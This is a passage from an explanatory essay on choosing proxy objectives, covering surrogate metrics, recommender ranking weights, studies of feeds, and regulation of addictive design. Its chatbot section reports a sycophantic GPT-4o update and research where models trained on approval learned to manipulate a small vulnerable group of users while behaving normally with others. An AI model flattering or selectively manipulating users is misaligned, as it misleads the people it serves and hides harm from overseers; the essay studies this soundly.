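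Adding measures makes surrogacy more plausible, because fewer paths to the outcome bypass the index. But *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy can still fail if early behaviour and the outcome share a hidden cause. People with plenty of free time may use a product more in the first week and also stay longer. The model then counts the effect of free time as an effect of early use, and overestimates how much changing early use will affect retention. At worst, a change raises the surrogate but lowers the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

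Results in practice are mixed. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, estimates from an index were indistinguishable from the effect on actual 18-month revenue. A policy that targeted customers using only their first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the status quo. Sigerson and colleagues also report a 21-month experiment on advertising load at the internet radio service Pandora, where estimates from observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Their workshop participants found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself. For example, visits in the first week can be used to predict visits in six months.

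### Users and experiments can give opposite answers

Teams often justify a proxy by showing that users who score higher on it stay longer. In a hypothetical app, half the users are light users who click on 5 items a week, and 40% of them stay for six months. The other half are heavy users who click on 20, and 80% of them stay. Across users, each extra weekly click is associated with retention about 2.7 percentage points higher.

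The feed then switches to misleading headlines. Everyone clicks 10% more, and retention falls by 1 point in both groups. The relationship between clicks and retention across users would have predicted a rise of about 3.3 points. Clicks look as good a proxy in the new data as in the old, because heavy users still click more and stay longer.

Comparing experiments avoids this mistake. Random assignment gives both versions the same mix of light and heavy users on average, so a difference in retention reflects the change in the product. The useful comparison is therefore between each experiment's effect on the proxy and its effect on the outcome. Here are five invented experiments:

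| Experiment | Effect on clicks | Effect on six-month retention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1% | +0.2 points |
| 2 | +2% | +0.3 points |
| 3 | +3% | −0.4 points |
| 4 | −1% | −0.1 points |
| 5 | −2% | −0.3 points |

The signs agree in four of the five experiments, but the correlation is only about 0.19, and the worst change has the largest click gain. Launching every change that raised clicks would gain 0.1 points in total if the effects add up, while launching only the one that raised clicks most would lose 0.4.

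Without experiment 3, the correlation would be 0.99. Five experiments are too few to estimate it well, but they give the team a reason to examine experiment 3. If that experiment rewrote headlines and the others didn't, clicks may still be a fair guide for changes that don't affect headlines. Participants in the workshop generally agreed that a surrogate index works well only among experiments of the same kind. One of them described how a team can break a proxy that used to work. Engagement after 7 days may have predicted engagement after 60 days in past experiments, but a team that sends a notification every 7 days can raise 7-day engagement without raising 60-day engagement.

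### Chance errors that flatter a proxy

Random assignment balances the groups only on average. In any one experiment, the new version may by chance get slightly more heavy users, which raises both its clicks and its retention. The estimated effects on clicks and retention can therefore be correlated across experiments even if the true effects aren't.

Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show why collecting more experiments doesn't solve this. If each experiment has *n* users, split equally between two versions, then on average

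covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + (4/*n*) × covariance across users.

The last term is the misleading relationship between heavy use and retention. It shrinks when each experiment has more users, but adding more experiments doesn't change it.

Correlated chance errors can make a poor proxy look decent. In a simulation in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023), the true effects on proxy and outcome had a correlation of 0.2, while the chance errors had a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The correlation between estimated effects is then about (0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / 3 = 0.53. With ten times as many users in each experiment, it would be about 0.28. Tripuraneni and colleagues call the example exaggerated, but in a real recommender they found many proxies whose chance errors had a correlation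 of about 0.6 with those of the long-term outcome.

An analyst can estimate the chance errors from the variation among users and subtract them. Alternatively, the analyst can split each experiment's users in half at random, then measure the effect on the proxy in one half and on the outcome in the other. The two halves share the true effects but not the chance errors. Sigerson and colleagues also suggest shuffling the records of who saw which version and repeating the analysis as a quick check. Any relationship that remains comes from chance errors alone.

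*The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) claims that these errors carry information about how candidate proxies rank. If so, an uncorrected correlation could still help a team pick the best proxy from a list, even while it overstates how good that proxy is.

The invented table above ignores chance errors, and measuring real changes in retention this small would take very large groups. If 60% of users normally stay, detecting a change of 0.4 points takes about 240,000 users per group (at 5% significance and 80% power), and detecting a change of 0.1 points takes nearly 4 million. With smaller groups, even the signs of the changes in the table could be wrong.

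### Combining measures

A measure that follows the outcome closely may be too noisy to use in a short test. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) compared 70 measures across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. Measures that detected effects more often tended to correlate less with the long-term outcome. The early value of the outcome itself had the highest correlation but detected the fewest effects. Some weighted combinations of measures were eight times as sensitive as the outcome and consistently moved in the same direction. But the paper measured the long-term outcome as its average over the last seven days of each experiment, which may be much too early to show an effect that takes a year.

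Tripuraneni and colleagues put both considerations into one formula. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its *estimated* effect and the *true* effect on the long-term outcome, which equals

*r* / √(1 + *v*),

where *r* is the correlation between the true effects on proxy and outcome, and *v* is the variance of the proxy's chance errors divided by the variance of its true effects. Suppose measure A has *r* = 0.8 and *v* = 8, while measure B has *r* = 0.5 and *v* = 1. A's quality is about 0.27 and B's about 0.35, so B is the better choice. With 16 times as many users, *v* falls to a sixteenth of its value, and A wins by 0.65 to 0.49. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) extends the idea by blending the proxy with the long-term outcome itself. It also advises running smaller and more numerous experiments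 when the proxy is excellent and large ones are costly.

On 307 real A/B tests, the weighted proxy of Tripuraneni and colleagues had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single measure. Even 0.30 is low. Under their assumptions, the proxy's estimated effect has the same sign as the true long-term effect about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The signs should agree more often for changes with large effects, but many changes have very small effects.

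Weighting also makes it easy to fool oneself. Suppose the team with five experiments had also recorded how often users came straight back after a click, and this rate changed by −0.2, −0.3, +2, +0.1 and +0.2 points. Clicks minus twice this rate has a correlation of about 0.90 with retention. But the team chose the extra measure and its weight after seeing experiment 3 fail. With four measures and a constant, it could fit almost any five results exactly. The new proxy needs to be tested on experiments that the team didn't use to choose it. Few firms have enough long experiments for this, which is one reason Sigerson's participants generally preferred simple proxies. They also wanted to be able to explain why a proxy had moved.

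### Guardrails and the list of what is missing

A good guardrail measures the damage that the easiest way of raising the proxy would do. The easiest way to raise revenue on a search page is to show worse results or more advertisements, and sessions per user should reveal the damage. The easiest way to raise clicks is to write misleading headlines, and a possible guardrail is the rate at which users return immediately after clicking.

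A guardrail needs a limit and a rule for uncertain results. Suppose retention may not fall by more than 0.2 points, and a test finds a fall of 0.05 with a margin of error of 0.3 either way. A rule that blocks only statistically significant falls would pass the change. But the data are compatible with a fall of 0.35, so a stricter rule would require a larger test before launch. The team needs to set the limit before it sees the result, or a large gain in revenue will tempt it to accept a little more harm.

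Averages can hide harm to a minority of users. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes an audit method that scores a proxy's reliability and finds segments of users for whom the proxy fails. New users are an obvious segment to check, because short experiments tend to overrepresent very active users. Anyone who doesn't open the app during the test is missing from the data.

Other omissions affect people outside the experiment. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, note that an experiment that divides users into groups can't capture the effect on advertisers or publishers, or how they respond. For a shopping agent, the written record might list what was not measured, such as effects on sellers, returns after 90 days, and customers who had already left, so that a later reviewer knows where to look first.

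### Long holdouts and Google's advertising load

A *holdout* is a group of users whom the operator keeps on the old system for a long time to measure slow effects. The group needs to be a random sample and keep the same members throughout. The operator can withhold one change to measure its effect, or everything a team launches in a year to measure the total effect, though the total doesn't show which change caused it. The operator should also reassign users to new groups before the next experiment. A fault at Bing once gave a group of users a very bad experience, and their behaviour had not fully recovered three months later, which would have distorted any new test on the same group.

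In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) used long experiments on Google's search pages to study whether users who see poor advertisements become less willing to click on any advertisement. This is hard to measure directly because showing more advertisements also has a large immediate effect on clicks. That effect varies with the season and with other changes to the system, and the variation can hide the slow change in users.

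They solved this by ending the experiment with a period in which both groups saw identical pages, so any difference in clicks had to come from what the users had learned earlier. To avoid waiting until the end, they also showed the new version to a fresh random sample of users each day. These users saw the same pages that day as the long-term group but had spent almost all their time on the old version, so comparing the two groups showed how far the long-term group had changed.

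Across ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, rising when the advertisements were good and falling when they were poor. Google then cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business, and conclude that short tests showing that "more ads equals more money" are misleading.

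The claim about the business is Google's own, and users' willingness to click on advertisements is a closer measure of revenue than of their welfare. Google did correct a misspecified objective once it had measured the long-term result, but a firm whose long-term revenue rose with more advertisements would have had no commercial reason to show fewer. The method is also slow, because each study usually took about three months and supplied a single data point for predicting the effect of later changes.

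Researchers can measure user welfare more directly by asking the members of a holdout how much they value the product. Since 2013, Facebook has shown no ads to a small random group of users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* compared this group with users who see ads and found no statistically detectable difference in how much the two groups valued Facebook.

### Waiting or acting on the proxy

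A short test misses more of a change's effect when users respond slowly. Sigerson and colleagues report that a ranking change on social media platforms takes about a month to reach half of its long-term effect on daily active users. If the effect follows an exponential curve, a two-week test shows about 29% of it and a three-month test about 88%.

Complete reversals seem to be less common. Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, and most workshop participants thought reversals rare. They named exceptions, including changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. When Facebook began to send only relevant notifications, for example, time spent on the site fell at first but after a year was higher than in the control group. Public evidence on reversals is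 limited, partly because firms tend to stop experiments with large effects early.

The rarity of reversals supports using an early reading of the right measure, but not replacing it with a different one. Waiting longer doesn't necessarily reveal that a measure is a poor substitute. Bing, for example, could have watched queries per user for months without learning that its results were bad.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) tested the trade-off between speed and reliability at Netflix by comparing predictions made after 14 days with outcomes after 63 days. According to *PROXIMA*, the two were consistent 95% of the time across 1,098 test arms, and launch decisions had a precision of 79%. So about one in five launches based on the predictions would not have passed on the 63-day result. At that rate, launching early is still beneficial on balance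 unless a wrong launch does more than about 3.8 times as much harm as a right one does good. The Netflix study concluded that the benefit of running more tests outweighed the extra reliability of waiting. However, because outcomes were measured at 63 days, neither figure would reflect harm that takes a year to develop.

*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) notes that users usually join an experiment over several weeks, so the outcome is known for the earliest users before it is known for the rest. An analyst can shorten the wait by fitting the prediction model to these early users. Otherwise the model has to be fitted to a group from before the experiment, which is safe only if the users, the treatment and the link between early behaviour and the outcome are all similar.

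An operator can also launch a change based on the proxy but keep some users on the old version as a holdout. Suppose a service with 10 million users launches experiment 3 because of its clicks, but holds back 5% of users. After six months the holdout shows the loss of 0.4 points, and the operator reverses the change. By then, about 38,000 more users have left than would have under the old version. If the change had been as good as experiment 2, the service would have lost only about 1,500 holdout users whom the new version would have kept. A holdout therefore loses few users when a change is good, but when a change is bad, it limits the damage only after six months and doesn't bring anyone back. The case for waiting is much stronger if the change is hard to reverse or is of a kind the proxy has been wrong about before.

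## Setting the objective of a recommender: clicks, watch time and approval

Once a team has chosen and tested its measures, it still has to turn them into a rule that ranks one post above another. Most large feeds use the same kind of rule. For each post the feed could show, a model predicts the probability that the user will take each of several actions. The feed multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals:

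score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + *w*₃ × P(report) + …

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten types of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). Twitter also published its weights that spring. A like counted 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5. Negative feedback, such as asking to see less of an author, counted −74, and a report −369.

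Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a photo of a friend's garden and a 1% chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185. An insulting post about a politician has a 4% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of negative feedback. It scores 0.02 + 0.675 − 0.148 = 0.547, so it ranks above the photo, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If the chance of negative feedback were 0.7%, the post would score 0.177 and rank below the photo. The order can therefore depend on how well the model predicts negative feedback that occurs only a few times in a thousand.

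Twitter's recommender weighted a reply 27 times as heavily as a like. The company explained that it first set the weights so that each action contributed about equally to the average score, then adjusted them to improve platform metrics. The ratio therefore need not reflect a judgment that a reply is worth 27 likes to the reader, and the metrics used to tune the weights are, like the weights themselves, proxies.

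### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that attracted clicks. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, even if viewers left after a few seconds. That year YouTube switched to watch time.

Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. The first gets 100 clicks and holds viewers for one minute, a total of 100 minutes. The second gets 40 clicks and holds viewers for six minutes, a total of 240. The first ranks higher by clicks and the second by watch time. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube engineers ranked videos by watch time. They trained a model to tell clicked videos from unclicked ones, weighting each click by the time watched. For the second video, which went unclicked 960 times, such a model learns odds of 240/960 = 0.25, close to the true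 average of 0.24 minutes per showing.

Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in 2021 that views fell by 20% immediately after the change. YouTube kept the change anyway and set a target of a billion hours of watch time a day, which it reached in 2016.

Watch time is also a flawed objective, because it can favour long videos over useful ones. A two-minute video may be all someone needs to fix a dripping tap, but a rambling fifteen-minute one adds more watch time. Goodrow acknowledged that not all watch time is equal. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued", and trains a model to predict the ratings other viewers would give. In 2019 it also began to demote videos that came close to breaking its rules. Goodrow reported that the time American viewers spent on such videos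 through recommendations, rather than subscriptions, then fell by 70%.

Critics had long claimed that YouTube gradually led viewers to political extremes. Milli and colleagues point to later studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so much of the viewing may have come from people who sought out those channels. Some of that evidence dates from after the 2019 change and can't show the effect of the earlier ranking.

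### Facebook gives points for comments

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges between friends and family, over passive viewing of videos and news. He argued that interacting with people was better for users' well-being, and expected them to spend less time on the site.

The *Wall Street Journal* described Facebook's scoring in 2021 from leaked internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. Comments earned the same points whether they were supportive or hostile. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Publishers and political parties also adapted their posts to the scoring.

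According to the *Washington Post*, Facebook began counting every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017. It cut the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on the site did not fall. The extra weight had caused harm without increasing activity, so the objective was misspecified even by the company's own standards.

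Another episode looks more like a conflict of interest. In 2020 Facebook stopped boosting posts about health and civic matters based on how likely they were to start long chains of reshares. According to an internal memo reported by the *Journal*, Zuckerberg did not want to extend this to other subjects if it materially reduced the total number of meaningful interactions. He may have been protecting the business, or the company may have come to treat its proxy as the goal. Facebook denied that a ranking change had caused social divisions that had been growing for decades. No published experiment measures the total effect of the 2018 change, and the leaked documents are only a selection of Facebook's internal records.

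### The case for trusting what people choose

Both companies could have replied that they should not second-guess their users. Watching a video takes time, but people can tell a survey that they prefer documentaries without giving up any time to watch one. Their answers may reflect who they would like to be, and a tired person may be better served by a comedy. If users' choices don't set the objective, the tastes of someone else, such as the operator or a regulator, must set it. Choices also reveal interests that people who write questionnaires would not think to ask about. A single click is weak evidence, but returning every day for years is stronger evidence, because the user has tried the product many times and could have left.

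Some evidence suggests that personalised rankings also benefit consumers. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) summarises a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who found that personalised rankings gave consumers substantially more surplus than showing everyone the same bestseller ranking, although the gains were uneven. Consumer surplus is the value people get beyond what they pay. Economists usually infer it from choices, so this result can't test whether choices are a good guide to welfare. Choices seem a safer guide for considered purchases than for the next video in a feed.

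People's choices can also contradict each other. Bursztyn and colleagues, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed. The average was $59. On average, the same students would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave. Many use the app partly because others do, so staying doesn't show that they are glad it exists.

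Self-control problems also weaken the case for inferring people's preferences from their behavior. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) used an experiment that paid people to use their phones less, and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If that is roughly right, most use still reflects people's preferences, but a ranking algorithm that strongly favors time spent will tend to promote content that people use because of poor self-control.

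### Two selves and one session length

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps because the guests keep eating. The guests may love crisps, or may wish someone would move the bowl. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and they treat the reflective self's view as the user's real interest. The platform in the model wants to make users better off but sees only how long they stay.

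A visit goes as follows.

1. The reflective self opens the app only if it expects the whole visit to be worthwhile.
2. Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective self while its interest lasts. The time it takes would have been worth *W* elsewhere.
3. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability *q*. Once its interest ends, further items are worth nothing to it.
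4. Each item also has a probability *p* of tempting the impulsive self, which then takes the next item without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness".
5. The user can leave only when the impulsive self is not tempted.

The reflective self's interest lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*. The impulsive self then adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each at a loss of *W*. Adding the two phases gives

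items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit per visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

Here are some invented feeds, with *W* = 1:

| Feed | *v* | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds reflective interest longer | 1.5 | 0.833 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Moreish | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very moreish | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
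| Too moreish | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-winded | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |

A platform that sees visits grow from five items to six can't tell whether users' benefit has risen to 3.0 or fallen to 1.5. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, visits lengthen until users suddenly quit. Visits are longest just before then, at about *p* = 0.71, where users gain nothing from them. At *p* = 0.75, a visit would leave users worse off, so they stop opening the app.

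The long-winded feed lowers welfare even when users don't act on impulse, because they have to go through ten low-value items to get what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging feed is worse for users than the best one, it must either tempt them more strongly to continue on impulse or hold their interest longer with items of lower value.

The equations also imply that, if *v* stays fixed, a change that lengthens visits helps users only if the share of the extra items that comes from reflective interest exceeds *W*/*v*. With *v* = 1.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

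What tempts people is often also enjoyable, so moreish content isn't always bad. Suppose *v* rises with moreishness *p*, as 1.5 + 0.5*p*, and *q* is still 0.8. As *p* increases, the benefit per visit rises from 2.5 to a peak of about 2.8 at *p* = 0.37, then falls. A platform that maximises engagement raises *p* to 0.82, where visits last about 9.5 items and users again gain nothing.

Engagement is a good objective if no available feed is very moreish and all have similar value per item. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad. If *p* is at most 0.05, *v* is within 0.02 of 1.5, and users of the best feed view five items per visit, for example, then maximising engagement leaves them at most 0.28 units worse off per visit.

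A platform can tell which kind of content it has by asking users how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. The platform can also ask how long people had wanted to stay. The difference between that and how long they did stay estimates *p*/(1 − *p*). Minimising this difference would be a poor objective, however, because people who never visit can't stay longer than they wanted.

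The model assumes that the platform wants to help its users, so the platform's error is misspecification. An ad-funded operator might know *p* exactly and still prefer longer visits. The model also assumes that users correctly predict how worthwhile a visit will be and that past use doesn't change their tastes. If habit makes people return to a feed that leaves them worse off, the harm can go beyond the point where the model's users quit. Some people would also object to letting the reflective self judge, because that self may undervalue an idle evening.

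### Clicks that hide how much somebody cares

Engagement can mislead even when users always choose what they like best. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a feed with two slots, from which the user picks one item or neither. Popular items are worth 1 on average to everybody. Niche items are worth a lot to a small fraction *f* of users and −1 to the rest, for an average value of zero. If *f* is 1%, they are worth 99 to that 1%.

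If *f* is small enough, a feed that maximizes engagement shows every user two popular items, so it never reveals who the fans are. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts with one item of each kind and drops the niche item for users whose choices suggest that they are not fans. When the platform weights future visits almost as much as the present one (a discount factor of 0.99), the exploring policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises users' utility by 53.4%. If only the next visit counts, it lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises utility by 29.3%.

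The two figures differ so much because each choice adds one to engagement, however much the user values the item. Fans choose something slightly more often than before, but they are too few to change total engagement much. Each fan's benefit is about 1/*f*, which adds about 1 to the average across all users, compared with about 1.86 under the popular-only policy.

A gain this large depends on the assumption that fans value niche items more the rarer they are. Besbes and colleagues also simulated other distributions of value, with a platform that didn't know the distribution in advance, and still found many cases in which exploring first reduced engagement only slightly and helped users considerably. Exploring is easy to try, since a feed that shows many items at once can give one slot to something unusual.

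### What experiments on real feeds have found

A feed adapts to its users, so an outsider who finds angry posts in it may only be seeing what those users wanted. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes this as a common criticism of audits that use automated accounts. Milli and colleagues tried to separate the feed's own effect from users' preferences by asking real users about their own feeds.

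In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also took the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each tweet came from. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

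| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with latest tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' own anger | +0.27 |
| Readers' own happiness | +0.12 |
| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

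Across all tweets, people slightly preferred those chosen by the engagement ranking, which supports the revealed-preference view. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than the latest tweets, even though Twitter's experiments had shown that the ranking increased time on the site. An operator could therefore be right to rank by engagement in general, but not for politics. The audit covered only one point in time, its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and they rated twenty tweets one by one, which is unlike scrolling.

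Experiments that changed people's feeds for longer have found smaller effects. Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election, in a study with more than 20,000 people on each platform. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes, including hostility to the other side, did not change detectably.

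Two more recent experiments on X did find effects. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days. This shifted the volunteers' feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement and moved some opinions in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no comparable effect, perhaps partly because users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. Switching in either direction did not significantly affect hostility between the parties.

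These studies measured political outcomes more than well-being. The best evidence on well-being comes from paying people to stop using a platform. Allcott and colleagues, in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), had 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users leave for either the six weeks before the 2020 election or only the first of those weeks. Compared with the shorter break, the longer one improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. These average effects are small, and they reflect the whole product, including friends' messages and advertisements, so they don't show how much of the harm came from the ranking objective. None of these experiments can measure how ranking changes what people post.

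### Surveys, controls, quality ratings and return visits

Surveys come closest to what users think on reflection, but they produce far less data than clicks. Platforms therefore train models to predict survey answers, as YouTube does, which makes the prediction a new proxy. Milli and colleagues tested what ranking by stated preference might look like by picking the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement feed. But most of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. The study had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a real feed might do better.

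Users can correct the feed with explicit controls, such as a button that rejects a channel, but few do, and the controls don't always work well. In a 2022 study with 22,722 volunteers, the Mozilla Foundation found that YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations and the dislike button only 12%.

Quality ratings add a judgement from outside the feed. After the 2020 election, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its quality scores for news publishers, the *New York Times* reported. Such scores can catch a falsehood that users enjoy and would never mark down. However, somebody has to decide what counts as quality, and publisher scores don't cover posts by friends.

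Return visits are harder to inflate than time spent within a visit, and in Kleinberg's model the reflective self decides whether to visit. But they still set a low standard, because users of the very moreish feed in the table get a benefit of only 0.2 and return as reliably as users who get 3.0. Return visits also take time to measure, and people may return because their friends are there.

Better objectives needn't hurt the operator's business much. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected evidence from people who work on these systems. They found strong evidence that ranking by engagement increases retention, and that adding quality signals and survey answers can increase it further. They also noted that ranking changes seldom affect well-being enough to show up in an ordinary experiment, so a team that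 adopts one of these signals to benefit users may never be able to confirm that it helped.

A recommender can also decline to recommend anything. Uğurel and Yabe propose that an app suggest an outing only if the user will probably be better off even after the cost of travel. They tested this only on simulated travellers. The idea suits restaurant recommendations better than an endless feed, whose operator has little reason to leave a slot empty.

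### Approval of chatbot answers

Chatbot developers measure users' approval with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These ratings are more deliberate than clicks, but like raters' scores in training, they usually come before anyone has tried the advice.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days users were posting examples of it praising absurd business ideas and endorsing harmful decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that, together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Adding a term to a weighted sum reduces the relative influence of the others, so adding even a sensible measure can do harm.

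OpenAI's tests before the launch had looked good. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, as you would expect if its flaw was pleasing people. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and launched the update. It has since said it will treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

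Later research suggests that the problem extends beyond one bad update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, so measuring return visits instead of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would not have revealed this harm.

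Average approval can also hide the manipulation of a small group of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. When only 2% of the users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving normally with the rest.

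### Addictive design in European and American law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the act through features such as infinite scroll, which the Commission said could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The company could face a fine of up to 6% of its parent's global turnover. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender (Computer Weekly, *European Commission*).

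In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram (Hutchinson, 2026, *EU Commission preliminarily finds Meta apps addictive*). On 6 November it issued another about TikTok that concerns the ranking itself. The Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even if the videos are about sadness or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The companies can contest all of these findings. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, notes that "addictive design" still has no precise definition, which may make it hard for an operator to know whether a given set of weights is lawful.

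American cases have mostly ended in settlements, but two juries found against the companies in March 2026. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had put profit before users' safety and that its platforms harmed children's mental health, and set a penalty of $375 million (Morris, *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*). A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). Both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection in early November, when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Morris cites a Bloomberg count of about 9,800 personal injury cases still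 pending against the four largest companies.

The largest settlement came in August 2026, when Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to nearly all US states, without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge has approved it, according to Outlook India's *Meta’s $18 Billion Settlement Explained*. The states had accused Meta of designing its apps to keep children online longer to increase advertising revenue, which would be a conflict of interest rather than a misspecified objective.

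The terms mainly limit how long and when teenagers can use the apps. They include a two-hour daily limit that parents can extend, a block on feeds from midnight to 6 a.m., and a pause after 15 minutes of continuous use. Kleinberg's model partly supports the pauses, which shorten visits and help users if the content is very moreish but otherwise do little. Meta can keep its personalised ranking, although teenagers can choose a chronological feed, according to Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?*. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, objects in The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026) that two hours of harmful recommendations are still harmful, and compares the limit to a daily ration of cigarettes. About $5.3 billion of the payment depends partly on whether other large platforms adopt similar protections.

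## Setting the objective of a trading agent: price moves, volume and profit

A trading agent's profit depends on when it is measured and on prices that the agent's own orders can move. This complicates setting the agent's objective, which seems easier than setting a feed's because the operator usually wants money and a brokerage account records it to the cent. A trading objective can lead the agent to lose the operator's money, or to make money by damaging the market for others. A reward that prevents one of these problems may not prevent the other.

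Designers commonly use four kinds of objective:

| Objective | What earns a high score | What it leaves out |
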